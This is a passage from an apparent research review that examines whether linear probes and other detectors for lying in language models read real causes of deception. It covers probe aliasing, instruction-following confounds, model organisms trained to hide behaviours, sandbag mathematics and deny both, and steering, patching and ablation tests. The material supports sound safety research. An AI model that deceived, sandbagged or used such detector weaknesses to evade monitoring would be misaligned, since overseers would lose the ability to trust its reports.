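The last column shows that a linear probe can still find the true bit, so the 0.006 doesn't mean that training taught the model to hide or discard the truth. Natarajan and colleagues' below-chance AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK could be misread the same way. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains that result, only that a below-chance score isn't enough to show that the model no longer represents the truth.

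The last two rows show that aliasing doesn't determine which quantity a probe will follow. Those models' answers to rivals did not depend on the bit, and the ally-fitted probes still tracked the truth fairly well. Which quantity a probe follows also depends on the layer. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe still tracked the truth in the first half of the layers, but in one run its AUROC fell to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 at layer 27.

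Besides changing the labels, fitting on both roles gives the probe about 700 examples instead of about 350, and some of them are rival trials like those in the test. Jayabahu did not compare probes fitted on equal numbers of examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Fitting on both roles also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

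Jayabahu's main concern is that the bit is stated in the system prompt, so the probe may read a leftover copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believes. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts that only imply the bit, for instance by giving the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted on both roles was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe detected something the model had computed. But in a repeat of the experiment, the model deceived only 54.5% of the time on rival trials and answered allies correctly only 73.3% of the time, and three attempts to train reliable deception about an implied bit failed. The remaining evidence comes from a single game with one-letter answers.

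### Frozen and refitted probes on the same trials

Aliasing also affects comparisons over time. Suppose a researcher fits one probe before training and another afterwards, and the second does worse. The model's representation may have changed, or the second probe may have learned the other of two labels that coincide.

Jayabahu separated these possibilities by keeping the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and testing 15 versions of the system prompt that differed only in their instruction about rivals. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials had truth AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on one version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. Differences in behaviour don't explain the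 spread, since two versions led the model to deceive rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%) but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe is not always better than a refitted one. When Jayabahu applied a direction fitted on stated bits to implied ones, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether the old direction still works, while a refitted probe tests whether any linear direction does. Jayabahu recommends reporting both before concluding that a representation has changed.

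### Steering with a direction that reads the truth

An AUROC of 1.000 doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. To test whether it does, Jayabahu steered the model by adding each probe's direction to the residual stream just before the model answered a rival. The steering strengths are multiples of the median length of the residual-stream vector at the steered layer.

Steering the reward-trained Gemma model with the direction fitted on both roles had almost no effect. Even at 1.35 times the median length, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. The instructed Gemma model left more room for change, since without steering it told rivals the truth on 41.9% of trials where the bit was 1. At layer 32, steering with the direction fitted on both roles moved that rate between 36.5% and 52.4%, while the ally-fitted direction moved it between 16.1% and 92.9%. The ally-fitted direction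 therefore had more effect on behaviour, even though its probe ranked the rival trials almost exactly backwards and the probe fitted on both roles read the truth perfectly.

At layer 32 of the reward-trained Gemma model, the two directions are about 57° apart, so they are not simply opposites. In the instructed model, they nearly coincide at layers 8 and 16, where steering with either has much the same effect. They separate at layers 24 and 32, where steering with the ally-fitted direction has a clearly stronger effect. They are furthest apart at layer 40, but neither has much effect there. The ally-fitted direction was also stronger in a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B. At about 1.09 times the median length, it made every answer truthful on rival trials with bit 1, while the other direction made none truthful.

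Jayabahu warns against concluding that the ally-fitted probe reads a cause of the deception. Each test adds the same vector on every trial. If the vector merely makes the model more inclined to answer "1", answers become truthful when the bit is 1 and false when it is 0, whether or not the model normally relies on that direction. As this explanation predicts, the rates of truthful answers for the two bit values moved in opposite directions where both had room to move.

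Ablation didn't settle the question either. Removing the direction left behaviour unchanged, but a refitted probe still recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000. Removing up to eight directions at layer 32 left the bit only weakly readable, but still above the shuffled-label baseline. Because the bit was still readable, the unchanged behaviour isn't evidence that the model ignores it.

### Instructions that coincide with lies

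Deception probes have their own version of this problem. The Goldowsky-Dill probe learns to tell an instruction to be deceptive from an instruction to be honest, and Apollo Research suspects that it partly detects text related to deception. How often does the instruction label agree with whether the model is lying? If the two instructions are equally common and the model lies at rate d_H under the honest one and d_D under the deceptive one, Jayabahu gives the rate of agreement as

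γ = ½ [(1 − d_H) + d_D]

In the secret-bit game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ, its average rate of following the two instructions, was about 0.785. If a model always obeyed (γ = 1), it would lie to rivals exactly when told to, and the data could not distinguish a lie detector from an instruction detector. Jayabahu fitted probes to the instruction in Gemma-2-9B and tested them on rival trials under the deceptive instruction, but only two of five wordings produced enough disobedience for a test. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC for ranking lies above truthful answers was 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for the other.

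The formula also implies that an instruction detector will pass a benchmark in which every lie follows an instruction to lie and every honest answer follows an instruction to be honest. To distinguish it from a deception detector, the benchmark must include both lies and honest answers given under the same instruction, or under no instruction.

### Detectors that fail on trained liars

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran tests of both kinds at the UK AI Security Institute. They count a model as lying when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false, and they compared four detectors:

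- One is the Goldowsky-Dill probe.
- Their new Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at the yes-or-no answer.
- A classifier asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks at how the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ.
- Another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the transcript, including the model's chain of thought, and judges whether it lied.

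In the first test, the models lied because a system prompt told or pressured them to. Each trivia question appeared once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that encouraged lying. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and a general index of model capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

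The second test used 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw in order to study it. They covered seven hidden behaviours and were all built on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B. One kind invents academic citations on AI safety, another deliberately does badly at mathematics in English, and another behaves as if it knows the user's gender. All deny the behaviour when asked.

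Such a test is worthless if the organism doesn't hold the belief it denies, since the organism might only have learned to produce certain words. When Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing organisms, they found little evidence that most of them held the relevant beliefs. In their own organisms, they kept only lies where the chain of thought showed the belief. They also checked some of the beliefs on tasks unlike the training data. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French. Across such tasks, the gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 assumed the intended gender 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so 78% of the time.

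The table compares lying by the organisms with prompted lying by their base models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
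| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that reads the chain of thought did best on the organisms, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues point out that they helped it by keeping only lies that a reader of the chain of thought could recognise.

Part of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold. An AUROC of 0.75 means the Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, was in the wrong place for these models. The threshold was also a problem in the original results. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the probe's reported detection rate only by setting the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. When they set it from each response's average score, which the probe uses, the share of lies detected on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

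The ranking also got worse. This may be because the organisms lied about different kinds of things from those used to build the detectors, or because training changed what lying looks like inside the model. To separate the two explanations, Cooney and colleagues produced the gender secret in an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B using only a system prompt. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions were again close to chance in balanced accuracy, so they fail on this behaviour even without training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so its losses on the trained version seem to come from the fine-tuning.

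The aliasing formula may explain why the Goldowsky-Dill probe did so badly here, though Cooney and colleagues do not test this. In the trivia test, the lies and the honest answers follow different instructions, so a probe could separate them by detecting the instruction. That would not work in the gender test, where the model lies about the user's gender and answers honestly about other things, such as the user's age, under the same system prompt.

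The fall for the Did-You-Lie probe is harder to explain. Cooney and colleagues refitted every trainable detector on each organism, so the fall can't come from applying an old probe to a changed model. But they fitted the probes on prompted lies. Prompted and trained lies seem able to look different even inside a single model, and the probe seems to have relied partly on something that only the prompted lies had.

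### What broader data can repair

If a probe reads a correlate because of its training data, better data should help. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and treats the comparison mainly as one between training sets. How well a probe separates lying from spurious concepts depends on what its training set contains.

Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-testing deception probes in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion about writing style. Probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks collapsed when the distribution of the text shifted. Jayabahu reports that a change of style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. Larger models had seemed harder to probe because the training data was too narrow. After Sachin Kumar added varied styles to it, detection was nearly perfect at both 4 billion and 27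 billion parameters.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) took this approach much further with FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Its labels mark knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. Nearly all of them contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact.

Much of the dataset breaks up the kind of coincidence Jayabahu describes. In a typical example, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, and "No" is the reverse. Because the data includes all four combinations, a probe has to use both the reply and the honesty of the first answer to succeed. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced transcript lengths, and mixed in text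 the models hadn't written so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut.

The resulting probes did well in settings far from the training data. In SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent secretly pursues a second task alongside the one it was given, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Performance was still improving when the researchers had used all their training data. The architecture changed as well as the data. Some probes were small networks that combined several layers and many tokens, although on most of the larger models an ensemble of linear probes came within 0.05 of them.

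Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the organisms from Cooney and colleagues and added one of their own. They asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have, and collected its denials. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms at mathematics. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the two studies selected lies and framed questions differently. But they show that probes can detect at least some lies a model learned in training.

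In one comparison, two model organisms both deny having a particular goal, in transcripts with the same structure, but only one is lying. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, so it must have read something other than the wording of the denial.

When asked about computer chips, the added organism steers users towards a particular cloud provider, but only if they are business customers. It denied this when either business customers or free users asked about it. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers, at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. They offer a similar explanation for the mathematics organism, on which the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the organism's deliberate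 mistakes. Both explanations are plausible but hard to rule out, since almost any missed lie could be attributed to a missing belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a much simpler detector, which compared the probability the model gave to a reply admitting the lie with the probability it gave to a reply denying it. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so the information was evidently easy to extract from these organisms. Lying is also only one form of deception. Anthropic points out on its Alignment Science Blog that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

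### What labels cannot show

Better data can separate labels that happen to coincide. If the style or the instruction varies independently of the lying, a probe that follows it will make mistakes, and fitting will correct them. This has to be done for each confounder, so someone has to think of the confounder first or collect data broad enough that it happens to vary separately from the lying.

Some correlates remain no matter how broad the dataset is. For example, deception may leave a trace in later activations. If the model records each lie, perhaps to stay consistent when asked about it, the record accompanies every lie and no honest answer, whatever the style or instructions. A probe that reads this record will be accurate on any dataset.

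The follow-up probes might well read a correlate of this kind. Both the Did-You-Lie probe and the FIBS probes use activations from an exchange that comes after the statement or action in question, so those activations cannot have produced a lie the model had already told. They may be computed from the representation that did produce the lie, or from the lie's text and information stored in the model, and the AUROC would be the same either way.

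Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, studied language models playing a game of social deception. Their linear probes had AUROCs above 0.95. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, and found two features that detected deception well. Steering with those two features did not make the model lie less. The features' accuracy could not show whether they cause lying or only correlate with it. The failed steering does not prove that they are mere correlates either, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or steering strength.

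## What steering, swapping and ablation can show

Failed steering in the Among Us experiments did not settle whether the detector reads a cause of deception, but interventions are still the only way to find out. A researcher can add to a representation (steering), replace its value with one from another input (swapping), or remove it (ablation). These methods test different things, so *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which examines how models represent whether an answer is correct, uses a version of each. They can also mislead in different ways.

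In the formulas below, h is the residual-stream vector at one layer and token, and w is the detector's direction, scaled to length 1.

### Steering

Steering replaces h with

h + αw

where the dose α sets the size of the push. The remaining layers then run on the changed vector. In the earlier example, the activation was (c, s) and the model lied when 2c exceeded 1. Adding 1 to c on an honest prompt makes that model lie, and adding 1 to s does nothing. If steering works, a push of that size along w is sufficient to bring the behaviour about. It doesn't follow that the model normally lies because its activations have moved that way.

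A large enough push along almost any direction can change the model's behaviour. Suppose a detector's direction is (0.1, 0.995), so it reads almost only s. A push of 6 along this direction on an honest prompt raises c from 0 to 0.6 and the tendency to lie to 1.2, so the model lies. It also raises s to about 6, although s never exceeded 1 in the data. Someone looking only at the behaviour would conclude that the detector reads a cause of lying.

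The basic control is a push of the same length in a random direction. *The Confidence Manifold* adds a second control, which uses only the part of the random direction at right angles to w. Researchers can also vary the strength and sign of the push. A direction that carries the behaviour should increase it when added and reduce it when subtracted, while general disruption looks much the same either way. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much more a push raises the probability of correct tokens than of random ones, which guards against a direction that merely shifts the whole output. It also scales the strength of the push to the spread of each probe's scores, because the same α had very different effects with different probes.

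*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses several of these controls. When Qwen3-1.7B is asked about something it doesn't know, it either declines to answer or gives a confident wrong answer. The wrong answers aren't deception, since nothing suggests that the model represents them as false. Kazei fitted a probe to predict which it would do from the activations just before the first word, then steered along the probe's direction on questions the model had answered wrongly. Steering by 0.9 times the typical length of the residual-stream vector raised the share of answers that opened like a refusal from 10% to 97%. Three random directions and a probe direction fitted to shuffled labels had no such effect at strengths below the vector's length. Above that length, one random direction disrupted some of the model's existing refusals, so a large enough steering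 vector can change the model's behavior through its size alone.

However, only 30% of the steered answers were refusals. The rest began with a phrase such as "As of" but still answered the question. Kazei then forced the model to begin with such a phrase without changing its activations, and again about a third of the answers were refusals. The direction therefore seems to control the opening words, and the rest of the answer seems to follow from them. A deception direction could work in the same shallow way, for instance by making "no" a more likely first word.

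Steering also did not identify a single refusal direction. Kazei derived one direction from the probe, one from a sparse autoencoder feature, and one by searching for the vector that best produced refusal openings. The three are between 50° and 81° apart, yet steering along any of them flips most wrong answers to refusal openings. A probe's accuracy did not predict the strength of its causal effect either. A probe refitted to the activations before a final rescaling step separated the two kinds of answer equally well but had half the effect.

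Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) fitted hallucination probes to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the direction between the average activations for right and wrong answers to trivia questions, and added it at one layer just before the model began to answer. They tried six strengths, up to three standard deviations either way. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. Steering at the last layer instead, or sampling the answers differently, also corrected nothing.

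Roy and colleagues give two possible explanations for why steering failed, and say that their experiments can't distinguish between them. The probes may detect only a correlate of hallucination, or steering at one layer and one token may be too narrow an intervention. The probes were also weak, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73. Kazei, who also found no useful effect from steering along a correctness direction, points out that a correct answer requires a particular fact, which a single direction can't supply. Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as successes, so a direction that made the model hesitate or abstain would also have scored 0%. A missing fact is much less of an obstacle for deception, because a model that deceives already represents the truth. The hallucination results are therefore weak evidence about whether deception directions are causal.

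### Swapping in a value from another input

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, avoids the choice of dose. The researcher runs the model on a second input, records its activation h′, and copies over only the part along w:

h + (w · h′ − w · h)w

The result has the second input's value along w and is otherwise unchanged. For a subspace with several dimensions, the researcher does the same along each. If the model then behaves as though the variable had the second input's value, that is evidence that the model uses the subspace to represent that variable.

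*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a benchmark. Llama2-7B completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". If a researcher replaces the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo, the model should answer "Asia". With the same swap, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". If it doesn't, the feature carries more than the continent. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Isolation score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. The benchmark averages the two.

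To test a deception detector this way, a researcher would pair a lie with an honest answer to the same question. Moving the value from the honest run into the lying run should make the model tell the truth, and the reverse swap should make it lie. The topic, the language and any role the model is playing should not change. If the detector partly reads role-play, the swap might change the model's honesty as expected but also change its role, which would fail the isolation half of the test.

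Huang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the subspace. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent instead of a probe, adjusting a subspace until swapping it produces the intended answers, while the model's weights stay fixed. A multi-task version also trains the subspace so that swapping it leaves other attributes unchanged. The table gives average scores for entities and for prompts that the methods had not seen.

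| Method of choosing the subspace | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Linear probe with adversarial training | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Subspaces chosen for prediction thus did worse than subspaces chosen for their effects. No supervised method could separate certain attributes. For example, a city's country and language kept changing together, perhaps because the model doesn't store them separately. Deception and the intention to follow a deceptive instruction might be similarly hard to separate.

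Distributed alignment search, however, can't show whether an existing detector's direction, w, is causal, because it may find a subspace that controls lying perfectly but is largely unrelated to w. Testing the detector requires a swap along w itself.

### Swaps that work through dormant pathways

A successful swap can still be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three internal units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, though changing it would change the output.

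Suppose that x is 1 and a researcher swaps in a value from a run where x is 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give if x were 5, although the swap didn't change the third unit, which normally carries x to the output. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the swap transferred part of that difference to the second unit, which is normally dormant.

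A probe along this direction would also predict x perfectly, because the first unit does. So a detector's accuracy can come entirely from a correlate even when swaps along its direction change the behaviour as predicted. Penalising the detector's score in training could then remove the correlate without changing the normal pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model keeps track of which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for that information in the residual stream after layer 8 and inside that layer's MLP. The MLP is a block that computes 3,072 intermediate numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of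 the intermediate space have no effect on anything later.

The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, above 100% it has reversed, and below 0% it has grown.

| What the swap replaced | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
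| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the swap leaves out the part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. That part must therefore have been supplying the difference that activated a dormant pathway. Replacing the whole activation should matter at least as much as replacing one direction of it, but it didn't reduce the preference at all. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction inside the MLP after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

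Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything that earlier components contribute at a token passes through it, so those components can't bypass a swap there as they can in an MLP. This helps deception probes, most of which read the residual stream. But it was harder there to separate out the part of the direction that later components read, because together those components read every dimension. To do it, they used the three attention heads that earlier work had identified as the main readers of name position. For a deception detector, a researcher would first have to find out which components read its direction.

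In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling any of this an illusion. They regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also note that the MLP swaps changed the model's prediction at most 4.2% of the time, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the partial shift significant because several components usually contribute to one prediction.

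Wu and colleagues also argue that the check is unfair because it would reject even the third unit of the toy network. Swapping along that unit changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping along only its readable part gives 1.8. However, the readable part gives 5 if it is scaled to length 1, as the swap formula requires, instead of being left at its shortened length. The readable part of the misleading direction also gives 5 when scaled this way, because a network with a single output has only one readable direction. The toy network therefore illustrates the problem but can't show whether the check works.

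The second premise of the argument about training concerns the deception the model normally produces. A pathway that becomes active only during an experiment therefore doesn't support that premise, whether or not we call the result an "illusion".

Dormant pathways are an extreme case of a general problem, which is that a swap uses real values but can combine them in ways that no input would. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from a point at (1, 0) and the second from a point at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this eventually happens for nearly every shape. They also measured such departures with three common methods, including distributed alignment search. A departure is harmless if it doesn't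 change what the later layers compute, but harmful if it activates hidden pathways, which may produce the behaviour the researcher hoped to see or have effects that the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues reduce the risk by penalising departures when they train the swap.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a simpler control, which compares interventions at two neighbouring tokens. The interventions pushed activations about equally far from their normal range at both tokens, but had markedly different effects on the confidence the model expressed. If they had merely disrupted the model, the effects should have been similar.

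### Ablation

Ablation removes the component along w:

h − (w · h)w

After ablation removes the component along w, any linear detector with direction w gives every activation the same score. If the model then lies less often, it was relying on that component, at least on the prompts tested.

Ablation can also give false positives. Suppose the component along w is normally 5 on honest prompts and 6 on deceptive ones. Ablation sets it to 0, a value the model never produces, so behaviour may change because the model has lost the 5 common to both kinds of prompt. Setting the component to its average value instead avoids this problem.

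False negatives are more troublesome. Suppose the model stores the same information twice, as c and k, and later layers use whichever is larger. Adding to either one makes the model lie, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so ablation would wrongly suggest that neither causes lying. Makelov and colleagues mention a related possibility, backup components that stay inactive until the value they back up changes. Later layers can also write the missing signal back into the residual stream. Removing w at every layer stops them from restoring it along w, but not along other directions, and probes refitted after an ablation often recover the information.

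*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies capitulation, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer because the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil ablated a direction at every layer. In eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they compared activations from episodes where the model gave in with those where it held firm on the same question. Before testing causal effects, they required an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions and a better score than shuffled labels would produce. Three models passed, all with at least 7 billion parameters. A direction that detected only whether the user had objected scored 1.000 in every model, so the failures weren't due to a broken procedure.

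| Model | AUROC | Capitulation before ablation | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (failed the 0.70 requirement) | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Ablation removed about a quarter of the capitulation in Qwen2.5-7B. In the smallest model, which served as the negative control, removing the rejected direction didn't change behaviour, which suggests that the procedure wasn't simply disturbing the models. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters causally, but its statistical significance doesn't, since the rejected direction also outperformed its shuffled-label baseline.

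The control is weaker than it sounds. Its interval includes −4.8, so an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B could have gone unnoticed. It also comes from a different model, and removing a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been a closer comparison. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Aamir and Bin Adil postponed ablating the 14-billion-parameter model, which could have tested for one. The remaining three quarters of the capitulation may come from other causes or from copies of the same cause. Capitulation also isn't necessarily deception, because the user may have changed the model's estimate of the right answer.

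### Directions that detect and steer but don't silence

Researchers can use a direction to detect and steer a behaviour even if removing the direction leaves the behaviour intact. This is true of some directions for refusal and sycophancy in open-weight models. One explanation is how researchers compute the direction. They often use the difference of means, which is the average activation on lies minus the average on honest answers.

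Suppose that s now tracks formality, and that the lies in the fitting data happen to be more formal than the honest answers. Lies average (c, s) = (1, 3), and honest answers average (0, 0). The difference of means, scaled to length 1, is w ≈ (0.32, 0.95), which points mostly towards formality. An informal lie has the activation (1, 0). Steering by −2 along w lowers c to 0.37 and the tendency to lie to 0.74, so the model stops lying. Ablation removes only the activation's component along w, which is 0.32. This leaves c at 0.9 and the tendency at 1.8, so the model still lies.

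The difference of means ignores how much activations vary within each class. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the direction that best separates them is

Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages. When the coordinates vary independently, this amounts to dividing each difference by its variance. If formality has a variance of 9 within each class and c has a variance of 0.1, the differences (1, 3) become (10, 0.33). That direction lies almost entirely along c, and removing it from the informal lie leaves c at about 0.001.

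Kazei's refusal data show the same geometry. The difference of means was 63° from the probe's direction. It lay along an axis on which the wrong answers varied widely, and it reflected the question's topic and how recent its subject was.

The correction works only if formality varies within each class. If every lie in the data were equally formal and every honest answer equally informal, dividing by the tiny variance would make the direction depend on formality even more. An ablation test on informal lies would still reveal the mistake, so it is worth running even when steering has worked.

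### Taking a truth probe apart

A direction may also have a causal effect as a whole even though much of what the detector reads has little effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model true and false statements, told it to judge them incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Under this instruction, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

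A sparse autoencoder had already divided the activations at the probe's layer into 16,384 features. Tiwari and colleagues ranked these features by how closely their directions align with the probe's. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature, which measures how sensitive the output is to that feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% from the top 16 to the top 200. Unrelated rankings would share less than one feature in the top 100 on average, so these rankings are related, but only weakly.

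They then removed features by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed about 1%. The table compares sets of 16 features, with results averaged over five runs.

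| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features closest to the probe's direction moved its score about three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. If training penalised this probe's score, changing those features would lower the penalty substantially while affecting the answers comparatively little. The probe as a whole is still causally related to the answers, since removing its full direction changed 18.1% of them. Features selected by both their alignment with the probe and how strongly they fire recovered nearly all of that effect. The contrast also shrank when Tiwari and colleagues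 ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, where the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

An intervention can change a model's answers without making it more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This was partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the rates also differed: about 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with about 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False", so the ablation didn't garble the text, but it may have biased the model towards one word. The experiment shows that these features help determine which word the model says, but not that they determine whether it deceives. Jayabahu's steering results had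 the same ambiguity.

### What a causally relevant detector would have to pass

A detector is causally relevant at one set of weights only if changing the activations it reads changes whether the model deceives. The best main test is to swap values along the detector's direction between lies and honest answers to the same questions, because the model really produces those values. These swaps should turn lies into honest answers and vice versa far more often than swaps along random directions that change the activations by the same amount, and they should leave other content unchanged. Swapping the whole activation at that point should also flip the answers. If it doesn't, the narrower swap is probably using a dormant pathway.

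The questions also need to be balanced, with "yes" as the honest answer to half of them and "no" to the rest. A direction that only makes one word more likely will then make about as many answers dishonest as it makes honest.

Steering should be able to both increase and decrease lying, at doses within the normal range of the activations. If ablating the direction reduces lying, the model was relying on it, which matters more for training than whether steering can produce a lie. If ablation doesn't reduce lying, the direction may still be one of several copies, so the detector shouldn't be disqualified until somebody has looked for the others.

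The Did-You-Lie and FIBS probes read activations from after the original statement. To show that either probe reads a cause of the lie, a researcher would have to intervene along its direction before or during the lie.

No experiment described so far meets this standard, and hardly any of them involved a model that lied unprompted. RAVEL and the GPT-2 experiments concern facts and names, while the refusal, hallucination and capitulation studies concern behaviour that need not be deceptive. Tiwari and colleagues told their model to answer incorrectly, and Jayabahu's models lied because of an instruction or a reward. The Among Us experiments come closest to unprompted lying, since lying is a way to win the game, but steering failed in them. Cooney and colleagues' model organisms would make a harder test, because they deny their trained behaviour without any instruction to lie.

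## What concept erasure removes and what it leaves

Ablating a detector's direction disables that detector, but another probe may still find the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) measured how often this happens in small sequence models trained on formal tasks. In the parity task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. In the bracket task, it tracks how many brackets are open. Neither task involves deception, but both have an unambiguous correct answer at every position to use as the label.

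Jiang fitted a linear probe for the answer, ablated its direction and fitted a new probe to the ablated activations. The new probe was as accurate as the old one. For bracket depth in a small transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after ablation. For parity in a small Mamba model, which carries a running state along the text instead of comparing tokens with one another, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Across 60 training runs with different tasks and architectures, 58 of the refitted probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

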